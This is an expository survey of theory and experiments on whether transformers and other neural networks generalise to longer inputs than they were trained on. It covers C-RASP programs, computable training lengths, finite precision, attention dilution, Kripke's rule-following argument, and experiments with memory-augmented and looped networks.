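Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to generalise to longer ones when the task can be solved by a short program in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP. In their experiments, as summarised in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalised to longer inputs in counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a sequence without repeats, all of which have RASP-L programs. Transformers had trouble with addition, parity and copying sequences that may contain repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Nobody could prove that no such program existed, because RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition.

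Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner chooses among the transformers that can read up to n symbols and that match the target exactly on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention that depends on the positions of symbols rather than the symbols themselves. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, which is twice the length it was trained on.

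The proof relies on there being only finitely many candidate algorithms. The C-RASP program corresponds to a transformer-like model that works at all lengths with a fixed penalty, so the learner never needs a model with a much higher penalty. Only finitely many distinct algorithms stay within that limit. Each wrong one fails on some input and is ruled out once n is large enough for the learner to see that input. Once all the wrong algorithms are ruled out, the learner can only choose a correct one.

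The version of C-RASP in this theorem has two extra instructions that use positions. One checks whether a position is odd or even (or fits any other repeating pattern), and the other looks a fixed distance back. Huang and colleagues use an argument about communication to show that some tasks still have no program. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input of 2N symbols and Bob has the second. Because the programs only count symbols of each kind or look nearby, Alice can tell Bob all he needs to know about her half in C log₂ N bits, where C depends on the program but not on N. She therefore has N^C possible messages. If the symbols are bits, her half can take 2^N forms, which eventually exceeds N^C. With C = 10, she has more than enough messages at N = 50, but at N = 100 there are over ten billion times as many possible halves as messages. Bob therefore can't always reproduce a long first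 half, so no program can copy arbitrary strings of every length. The same limit applies to addition, since adding zero to a number means copying it.

Showing that no program computes parity requires a separate proof. Roughly, as the number of 1s rises, a fixed list of comparisons can change its result only a limited number of times, whereas parity changes with every extra 1. More surprisingly, no program can report which of two symbols came last when any number of blanks may follow, because counts don't record order and looking back a fixed distance isn't enough.

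Experiments agree with these predictions. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Their tests included 17 simple formal languages, where the task was to predict which symbols could legally come next. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on all 13 languages with programs and on none of the other four.

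In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) then found an algorithm that decides whether any given language recognised by a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. The answer can differ even for two languages that look almost alike. Strings in the first language are built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second from ab and aabb. If a is a step up and b is a step down, each string traces a path that starts at level 0. In the first language, a block bbaa passes through level −1 twice and level −2 once, so a program can check, whenever the path returns to zero, that it has visited level −1 exactly twice as often as level −2. In the second language, the path visits level 1 as often as levels 0 and 2 together, whether or not the blocks are correct, so the same kind of check can't detect an incorrect block. The first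 language has a C-RASP program and the second has none, and transformers trained on the two languages performed very differently on longer strings.

The team tested 125 such languages, again training on strings of up to 50 symbols but testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for languages with a program and usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the rest. For each language, the team chose the model settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs fitted held-out short strings perfectly, and reported the best of the five in the main results. The successes therefore show that training can find a general solution when a program exists, but it may often miss it. The failures on languages without a program are stronger evidence, because they occurred despite all this help. Only an analysis of a successful network's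 weights can settle whether it really runs the program.

### Learning eventually and knowing how much is enough

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that N₀ exists but doesn't give its size. Learning in the limit, which Gold defined in 1967, has the same limitation. In the version relevant here, a learner receives all labelled examples up to a certain length, then all those up to a greater length, and so on, and proposes a rule each time. It learns in the limit if, from some point on, it always proposes a correct rule, but it may never be able to determine that it has reached that point. For example, if we know only that the rule accepts finitely many strings, a learner that has seen every string of up to 1,000 symbols still can't rule out that the rule accepts a string of 1,001 symbols.

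Chen and colleagues ask for something stronger, a computable function that takes the complexity of the true rule and returns a training length that is certain to be enough. For finite automata with c states, the 2c − 2 of the previous section is such a length. They also prove bounds for simple C-RASP programs. The simplest ones accept a string of n bits when

a · (number of 1s) − b · n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Majority is the case a = 2, b = 1, d = 0. For these programs, a training length on the order of T² is enough. For a restricted family of two-layer programs with K counts in the first layer, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K.

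Chen and colleagues prove that such a function exists for a given class of rules exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two rules in the class are equivalent, meaning that they agree on every string. The argument about context-free grammars in the previous section is one instance of this result.

### Why C-RASP has no computable training length

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that full C-RASP fails this test, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as x² + y² = z². Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. For any Diophantine equation, Yang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

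The first step is to break the equation into three kinds of pieces: x = c for some constant c, x + y = z, and x · y = z. Strings represent numbers by how often each letter occurs, so xxyyyzzzzz stands for x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5. A program can check the first two kinds by comparing counts directly.

C-RASP has no instruction for multiplying two counts, so products need a special pattern. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

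xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. The capital letters are extra symbols for bookkeeping. The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks that the x's come first, that y and Y alternate, that z appears only before the y in a block and Z only between y and Y. At every y, the number of z's so far must exceed the number of Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, and at the end of the string, the two must be equal. Together these checks force each block to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product. Every check is a comparison of sums and differences of counts.

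The last part of the construction joins the strings for all the pieces with separators and requires each variable to have the same count wherever it occurs. A string that passes every check encodes a solution to the equation.

If an algorithm could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, it could determine whether an equation has a solution by comparing the equation's program with one that rejects every input. No algorithm can determine this for every equation, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for C-RASP. By Chen and colleagues' criterion, there is therefore no computable training length.

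For programs of any given size, some sufficient length exists, because there are finitely many such programs and any two that differ do so on some string. But no computable function of program size bounds this length from above. The result carries over to transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, since these recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. It is also consistent with the bound above for two-layer programs, a restricted family that can't compare a difference of counts with a constant and so can't express even the bracket program.

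If the transformer also rounds inside attention, as it must on real hardware, it can count only up to a threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length can then be computed, and that it is exponential in the size of the program. In the worst case, training strings must be that long. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's needs just 20 bits to store that number. A program that rejects everything gives the same answer on every other string, so a learner that has seen only shorter strings can't tell the two apart.

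A training set containing every string up to an exponential length would be doubly exponential in size. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* shows that a learner can learn these threshold-counting programs from only the strings with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then a b". There are only exponentially many of those.

The same paper uses this bound to help explain why transformers fail to generalise on parity even when inputs contain at most 50 a's. This restricted version does have a C-RASP program, which lists the permitted counts: 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The program needs 26 comparisons, and its size grows in proportion to the limit k, so the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k. A program for "more than k a's" needs only one comparison, with a number about log₂ k bits long. Its bound is polynomial in k, and transformers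 generalised almost perfectly on that task. This brings back the original conjecture's condition that the program be short, which the theorem about N₀ had dropped. The explanation is incomplete, because an upper bound on the number of examples can't show that a learner needs that many.

### Chain of thought on longer inputs

Chain of thought lets a transformer represent any Turing machine. Kraus and colleagues examine whether this gets around these limits when the model has to continue its chain of thought correctly on inputs longer than those in training. They treat the chain as text that a C-RASP program generates token by token, and apply Huang and colleagues' idealised learner to it.

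A chain of thought helps with parity, the task of deciding whether the input has an even or odd number of 1s. For the input 1101, the chain is E O E O, where E stands for even and O for odd. The model starts with E and alternates until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, and the last letter is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare two counts and look at the previous letter, both of which C-RASP allows.

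But with a finite alphabet, no chain of thought that C-RASP can generate solves a problem outside TC0, however long the chain is. The proof again uses Alice and Bob, but now Alice has the whole input and Bob writes the chain. He needs only a fixed number of counts from her, each between 0 and the input length N, so the number of possible messages grows only polynomially with N. With five counts and an input of 100 symbols, for example, there are at most 101⁵ messages, or about ten billion. Her message determines the entire chain and therefore the answer, so a constant-depth circuit can skip the chain, compute the counts and look up the answer in a table. Unlike the lookup table for addition, this table has a row for each combination of counts rather than for each input, so its size stays polynomial.

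A transformer with chain of thought can represent both evaluating formulas and tracking five objects. But if these tasks are outside TC0, the idealised learner can't reliably extend them to longer inputs, meaning that for some schedule of test lengths it fails at infinitely many training lengths.

The team's second theorem avoids this barrier by letting the alphabet grow with the input. Simulating a Turing machine is difficult because the model must refer to arbitrary cells on the tape and find the latest symbol written in them. The second operation is another version of reporting which symbol came last. For the first, Kraus and colleagues give each cell its own token, called a signpost, and the model can match signposts without treating each one separately. For the second, the chain records changes instead of values, so the model can find the current symbol by counting changes, regardless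 of their order. If a cell starts at 0 and the record shows 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now holds 1.

With these two devices, chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and its length is at most proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A version of the idealised learner for growing alphabets then generalises to longer computations. This guarantee only holds up to a maximum test length chosen in advance, because the model must learn during training every signpost that a long input will use. Short training examples can cover the full list of signposts because each example starts at a random point in it.

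To test these ideas, the team trained transformers with 25 million parameters on lengths of up to 30 and tested them on lengths of up to 60. On parity, the alternating chain generalised to twice the training length, while a naive chain failed. Signposts markedly improved results on formulas. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further. These results are from the best three of seven random seeds, which the team selected using data that included lengths longer than those in training.

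The team also prompted three existing language models, the largest of them Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using numbers as signposts in the worked examples. This generally improved accuracy on formulas and rearrangements, especially at the longer lengths of up to 30. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without intermediate reasoning, and they did much better when comments in the code recorded each change. These results are good evidence that the format of the text matters, for the reasons the theory suggests, but doubling a length of 30 gives only weak support to a claim about arbitrary Turing machines.

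### Ideal learners and real training

The learners in these theorems fit their data perfectly and find the simplest solution, or something close to it. Most also train on every string up to some length. Over a two-letter alphabet, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ strings of up to 50 letters, while Yang, Veseli and colleagues' networks trained on about 8,000 examples per language. Real networks can evidently succeed with a tiny fraction of the data that the theorems assume, but they aren't guaranteed to find the simplest solution.

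For this reason, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large transformer with random initial weights to mix many computations chaotically, at least until it finds one it can improve by focusing on it more. The idealised learner skips this stage. Parity with hidden positions, from the previous section, shows that this omission can be serious, because the gradients may contain almost no information about a rule even when its description is very short.

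The negative results seem to hold up better. Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is hard with complete data and perfect optimisation, it must be harder still for gradient descent on a limited sample. This holds for programs that agree on all short strings. But these are worst cases, and the programs built from Diophantine equations don't resemble anything people train transformers to do. Quite short strings are enough to identify a rule like majority. The theorem is also about perfect accuracy at every length, so it doesn't rule out a learner that is reliable up to a million symbols and wrong somewhere beyond.

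For someone training a model, the unknown size of N₀ may be the most serious gap. If N₀ exceeds the training length, the model can fail on a task that it would have learned from somewhat longer examples, and the failure looks the same as it would on a task that has no program. Yang and colleagues recount a 2021 study of addition in which transformers trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. But after training on 30-digit numbers, they could generalise to 60 digits. Ordinary addition has no C-RASP program, so Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict this success, and it may well fail at greater lengths.

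## Theory: what "any input size" can mean on a finite computer

The theorems about C-RASP concern programs that are correct on inputs of every length. No physical computer can meet that standard, because each has finitely many states. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, so its memory has a fixed number of possible states, 2^(137 billion).

Suppose a machine with S states reads a string from left to right and must decide whether it is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. There are infinitely many runs of a's but only S states, so two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If i b's follow, the machine gives the same answer in both cases, although only the first string has equally many a's and b's. Every machine with finitely many states therefore gets some input wrong. Checking whether a string of bits has an even number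 of 1s takes only two states, but a physical machine that does this still wears out after finitely many bits. Strictly speaking, then, no physical computer can compute any function on an unlimited set of inputs.

It makes sense to say that Python adds whole numbers of any size, even on a finite computer, because it uses the same short addition routine for ten digits and for ten million. The routine fails when the computer runs out of memory or time, but the same code can add larger numbers on a bigger computer. A Turing machine likewise separates a fixed, finite table of rules from a tape that grows as needed.

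### How much memory a task needs

Tasks differ greatly in how much memory they need as the input grows. The table is for a machine that receives its input one symbol at a time (one column at a time for addition) and doesn't have to store its output.

| Task | Bits of memory | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary addition, n columns from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
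| Counting the 1s among n bits | about log₂ n | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Reversing n bits | n | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Parity needs one bit to store the running parity, and addition needs one bit to store the carry. Counting needs about log₂ n bits, because the count can be any value from 0 to n. To reverse a string, the machine must read all of it before writing anything, because the first output symbol is the last input symbol. At that point, it must be in a different state for each of the 2^n possible strings, because each requires a different output.

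The memory a machine needs also depends on the order in which the input arrives. If the columns of a sum arrive from the left, a carry from further right can still change every digit in a run of columns that each contain exactly one 1. The machine has to store the length of that run, which takes up to log₂ n bits. If the whole first number arrives before the second one starts, as in a typed sum, the machine has to store all n bits of the first number.

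### Recurrent networks and counters

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item it updates its state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that such networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can imitate any Turing machine. But as *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains, the construction needs unlimited computing steps. It also needs numbers with as many digits as necessary, because it stores the Turing machine's entire tape in a few of them.

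*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows how quickly this construction fails on real hardware. One version of it adds a 0 to a stored stack of bits by replacing a number g with g/4 + 1/4. Starting from 0, this gives 0.25, 0.3125, then 0.328125, and each step needs two more binary digits. A 32-bit number runs out of digits after roughly 15 steps. With any fixed precision, a network has finitely many states, and *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks are then exactly as powerful as finite automata.

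Some recurrent networks can count beyond the lengths they were trained on. Weiss and colleagues compared two common types, the LSTM and the GRU. An LSTM can repeatedly add 1 to a number in its state or subtract 1 from it. A GRU keeps every number in its state between −1 and 1, so it must make finer distinctions to count higher. They trained both on runs of up to 100 a's followed by equally many b's. The LSTM was correct for runs of up to 256. Beyond that, it began to accept strings with one b too many, because its steps up and down were not quite equal. The GRU began to make the same mistake above 38, well within the lengths it had trained on.

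The number format limits how high an LSTM can count even if every step is perfect, although Weiss and colleagues call its counting unbounded. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that places the point. The standard 16-bit format has 11 significant digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in machine learning, has only 8, so it can represent every whole number only up to 256. To add 1 to 256, the hardware shifts the digits of the 1 to the right until the exponents match, which, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, can push digits out of the available space. The result, 257, needs nine digits and rounds back to 256, so the counter stops increasing. A 32-bit floating-point counter stops at 16,777,216 for the same reason.

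Theoretical papers often avoid this problem through their definitions. For example, *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) describes its models as having finite precision but lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the maximum input length. That is enough precision for counting, but a fixed number of counters still can't recognise palindromes, for the same reason that C-RASP programs can't copy arbitrary strings.

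### Memory that can grow

A network can also have a memory outside its state. The Neural Turing Machine (2014) reads from and writes to a bank of memory cells. If its precision is finite, this memory alone doesn't make it more powerful than a finite automaton, as *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out, because the number of cells doesn't grow with the input. But networks with a growing memory are Turing complete even with bounded precision, according to *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023).

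Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, tested whether trained networks keep their program separate from their memory. Robinson rounded the values inside two networks to a few levels and counted the distinct states they used when checking brackets. One network, which had a separate memory with read and write positions that moved by at most one cell per step, used 76 states at every input length tested. The other, a Neural GPU, computes and stores data in the same cells, and the number of distinct values it used in a cell grew exponentially with input length. If that growth continued, the network would run out of values at some length, however many cells it had. Robinson cautions that the growth might level off and might not be what caused the network's errors.

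A transformer's memory is mostly the text in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. A window of a million tokens can't hold two numbers of 600,000 tokens each, whatever algorithm the model has learned, and any chain of thought has to fit in the same window. A larger window helps only if the same weights still work at the new positions.

Limited precision can prevent this. Many transformers mark positions by rotating vectors through angles proportional to the position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, positions 256 and 257 round to the same number. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that this format makes the scores depend on more than distance, and that the effect grows with the length of the context. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters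 kept dropping the last digit of numbers it had to recall from long texts, so that 7418118 became 741811. The developers fixed this by computing the rotations with 32-bit numbers. Higher precision only raises the limit, though. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) shows that 32-bit numbers also eventually fail to distinguish neighbouring positions.

Finite precision limits a transformer's outputs as well. If the model always writes its most probable next token, the prompt determines the whole output. A model that can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length can therefore produce only finitely many outputs from them. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that the length up to which every text can be produced by some prompt grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt.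 In experiments, they searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text. This usually worked up to a critical length, which rose almost linearly with the number of vectors.

With a stronger assumption about rounding, they prove that the total number of outputs is finite even if prompts can be of any length, so no such model can copy every string. They link this to another of their experiments, in which models trained to copy up to 50 symbols failed abruptly on longer strings. That would mean the models hit a limit of their architecture, which is hard to believe because the proven limit is far too high. Even if each of the 1,000 numbers in a vector had only a few distinguishable values, the length at which the limit takes effect would be a number with hundreds of digits. More likely, the models never learned to copy strings of every length.

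### Attention dilution

Attention has a weakness of its own on long inputs. Suppose that a model needs one item out of n, and that this item's attention score is Δ higher than the scores of the other n − 1, which are all equal. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the relevant item gets the weight

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

With Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,000, so the weight falls to one half when n is about 22,000. The other items together then contribute as much to the average as the relevant one.

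| Number of items | Δ = 5.7 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 18% | 97% |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 2.2% | 77% |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must happen eventually in any standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary. The attention scores in such a model stay between fixed limits at every input length, and if they never differ by more than δ, no item among n can have a weight above e^δ/n. In two of Google's Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, the average difference between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head was 5.7 to 5.8, so an average head would fail to pick out a single item among a few hundred others. But the heads varied widely. The largest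 difference was 32.7, which would be enough to pick out one item among a hundred trillion, so the sharpest heads have no such problem at any realistic length.

The team also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 percent on 16 items to 81.3 percent on 256 and 12.4 percent on 16,384. A model can fail in this way even when it has learned the right rule. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) examined attention that had learned to select the position a fixed number of places back. On longer inputs, the correct position still had the highest weight, but that weight shrank roughly as the formula predicts.

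Dilution doesn't always matter. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a layer can cancel out the contributions of irrelevant items, leaving a weak but clean signal that later steps can amplify. Dilution matters most when the irrelevant items resemble the relevant one, as in searching a large collection of documents.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in such a search. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a question, using 256 documents at a time. With 500 documents, it was right 95.8 percent of the time, and the relevant document supplied 91 percent of the attention output at a decisive layer. With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, that share fell to 1 percent and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. Part of the drop came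 from worse attention scores. With 10,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer ranked the right document first for only 8 percent of questions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that has since been superseded, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the same task, though the team couldn't examine its attention.

To keep the relevant item's weight at one half, Δ has to grow like the natural logarithm of n, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also derives. This growth is slow, from 13.8 for a million items to 20.7 for a billion. One remedy is to multiply all scores by s · ln n, for a constant s. The relevant item's weight becomes about 1/(1 + n^(1−sΔ)), which no longer shrinks with n if sΔ is at least 1. In the document search, this scaling raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 percent. Keeping only the 256 best-scoring documents for the later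 layers raised it to 18.8 percent, close to the 20.2 percent of a conventional search model. Both remedies depend on the right document already scoring well.

The same problem limits methods that sharpen attention after training. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the sharpness according to how spread out the weights were, but accuracy on inputs of 16,384 items rose only from 12.4 to 14.0 percent. Putting all the weight on the top-scoring item can reduce accuracy, because that item is often wrong.

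Another option is to give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) argues that this is enough even if Δ doesn't grow. However, zero weights make training harder. An item with a weight of zero sends back no gradient, so training can't correct the model if it ignores the item by mistake. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the exponential with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and found that performance got worse.

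### Is a bounded task just a table?

One might object that if every real machine handles only finitely many inputs, the distinction between a rule and a lookup table is meaningless. For example, addition on numbers of up to 128 bits is a finite table, and any machine that adds them correctly gives the same answers as that table.

But a machine can give the same answers as a table without containing one. The table for 128-bit addition has about 10^79 bits, close to the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a chip that correctly adds random 128-bit numbers can't contain it. Learning a table also takes far more data than learning a short program. A billion examples cover only one in 18 billion pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a learner that only stores them can't add the other pairs. For a learner that looks for short programs, the data needed depends instead on the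 size of the program, as it does in the Occam bound and in the training length that Yang and colleagues prove sufficient for fully rounded transformers.

With more memory, the carry loop can also use a longer tape without further training, whereas a table gains only blank rows and a fixed circuit gains nothing. Two devices can therefore agree on every input they can currently accept but behave differently if given more memory.

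### Kripke's argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned whether facts about a finite machine can settle which function it computes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. He defines "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit quus as well as plus, so Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus. He argues that how they would answer for larger numbers doesn't settle this, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in and people are also disposed to make mistakes.

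Kripke applies the same argument to machines. A calculator accepts finitely many inputs, so infinitely many functions fit its behaviour and differ only on larger numbers. It can also malfunction, but we can identify an unexpected answer as a malfunction only if we already know which function the calculator is supposed to compute. We normally settle this by asking what the designer intended. This helps less with a trained network, because its developers chose the task but didn't write the procedure.

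The usual reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, while performance is what the speaker says, which also depends on limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. By analogy, a machine computes addition if it would give every sum correctly with unlimited memory and no breakdowns.

Kripke objects that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do; they might go mad. If we stipulate that the enlarged brain still adds correctly, we have assumed the answer. Jerry Fodor replied in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that science relies on such idealisations all the time. Physicists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic. The reply is more convincing for computers than for brains, because engineers can add memory and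 see what happens.

However, the enlarged machine is still finite, and there could be a quus-like exception at inputs too large for it. Such exceptions usually make a program longer, which is a good reason to consider them unlikely. Kripke replies that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses but can't explain what makes one of them true. I think engineers can accept that, since they face the same uncertainty about every law they rely on.

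A more practical worry is that people can use the idea of competence to excuse any failure. If a model adds 20-digit numbers but not 50-digit ones, its defenders can always say that it has learned to add and only lacks some resource. A Turing machine clearly separates the resource, its tape, from the program, its table of rules. In a network like the Neural GPU, which computes and stores data in the same cells, it is much less clear what counts as more memory for the same program.

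### A usable standard

The claim can be tested if its defenders must name the missing resource and supply it. A model can then be said to compute a function for inputs of any size if it is correct on every input that its memory, precision and time allow, and if its failures on larger inputs disappear when those resources grow while its learned weights stay the same. *Neural Computers* (2026) proposes a similar test for Turing completeness in practice, in which the same system, given more memory and context, should carry out longer procedures "rather than failing by a different shortcut each time".

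Some failures clearly pass this test. The model that dropped the last digit of long numbers stopped doing so when its positions had more precision. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clearer case, although it concerns general text prediction. With the same bfloat16 weights, Pythia-70M, a small language model, had an average prediction loss of 6.68 with bfloat16 arithmetic and 4.56 with 32-bit arithmetic. Its scores for possible next tokens were typically around 1,061, with a typical gap of only 0.73 between the top two. Bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the gap was lost in rounding.

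A lookup table fails the test. The document search model is harder to classify. Its accuracy partly recovered when its scores were scaled with the number of documents, but most of the loss remained, so it hadn't learned a scoring method that works for collections of every size. Random errors at each step are a separate problem, since more memory alone doesn't remove them.

Tests of this kind can cover only finitely many sizes. A proof can show that an explicit program is correct for all sizes, assuming it has enough memory and time. To prove the same of a latent program, someone would first have to work out its procedure from the weights.

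## Experiments with networks that repeat a learned step

Adding longer numbers by the schoolbook method takes more steps but no new rules. To test whether a network has learned such a method, researchers train it on small examples, then test it on larger ones with more steps allowed. The weights stay the same, so the network can succeed only by reusing what it learned on the small examples.

A pass rules out a lookup table and any procedure that works at only one length, but no finite test can prove that the network is correct at every size. Researchers also try only a sample of the inputs at each size they test. If a network solves 30 random problems out of 30, its true error rate could still be as high as almost 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 6,400 correct answers out of 6,400, that upper limit falls to about 0.05 percent. Random samples also tend to miss rare, difficult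 inputs, such as sums in which a carry passes through many digits.

A network can also get the right answers by an unintended method. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained transformers to follow chains of facts, such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which has two hops. After training on chains of up to 40 hops, some models did well even on 80. The team then replaced parts of the network's internal state with values from a different chain, and found that the model's answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In that dataset, those relations nearly determined the correct answer, wherever the chain started. The team rebuilt the data so that each relation matched the 200 entities one to one. Two chains with the same relations but different starting points then always ended at different entities, so the model had to use the whole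 chain, and the results were much more modest.

### Copying, arithmetic and mazes

An early experiment of this kind used the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate bank of memory cells. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) trained it to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it wrote one vector twice, which pushed all the later ones back by one place. An LSTM without the extra memory broke down soon after the length passed 20.

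The memory showed that the network did this by writing each vector to the next location, returning to the start, and reading the locations in the same order, much as a program written by a person would. This is harder than it sounds because the network spreads each read and write over many locations, with weights that sum to one, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. If each move to the next location put 80 percent of the weight in the right place and 10 percent on either side, only about 9 percent would still be in the right place after 100 moves. The network can sharpen the weights after each move, and Graves and colleagues thought that without sharpening it would probably lose precision on long sequences.

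The duplicated vector therefore looks like a mistake in carrying out a procedure the network had learned. The memory had only 128 locations, so longer sequences overwrote their own beginnings, but the number of weights doesn't depend on memory size. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, later reported highly accurate copying at six times the training length.

In a second task, the network had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then write an end marker. It trained on up to ten repetitions. When asked for more, it kept copying fairly accurately but could not tell when to stop, and it wrote an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspected that this was because the network received the number of repetitions as a single magnitude, which doesn't generalise easily beyond a fixed range.

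In 2015, Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, which holds its input in a grid of cells and applies the same local update to every cell at each step. The number of steps equals the length of the input. They trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and their best networks made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

A year later, Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever looked for inputs on which such networks fail. One network multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly and answered 2 × 2 correctly, but it could fail on the same problem with a long row of zeros in front of each 2. A string of 100 random digits begins with ten zeros only once in ten billion cases, so random tests would almost never reveal this failure. Zeros are the easiest digits in schoolbook multiplication, which suggests that the network was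 not using that method.

In 2021, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on mazes of 9 × 9 cells and tested them on mazes of 13 × 13, about twice the area. Information travels only between nearby cells in each iteration, so longer paths need more iterations. When run for more iterations than in training, the networks solved larger mazes that they had failed to solve with the original number.

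In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues found that the answers of networks that repeat a learned step got worse after too many iterations, a problem they called overthinking. They reduced it by giving the network a fresh copy of the problem at every iteration and by training it to behave the same way at each one.

### Which kinds of memory generalise

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compared several designs on a larger scale in 2022. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of up to 500. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them.

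Regular languages, such as parity, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages can also need a stack, a store in which only the most recent item is accessible. A stack suits reversing a string because the last symbol to go in is the first to come out. Context-sensitive languages can need a tape on which the machine moves back and forth. For example, to write a string twice in its original order, the machine has to get back to the first symbol it stored.

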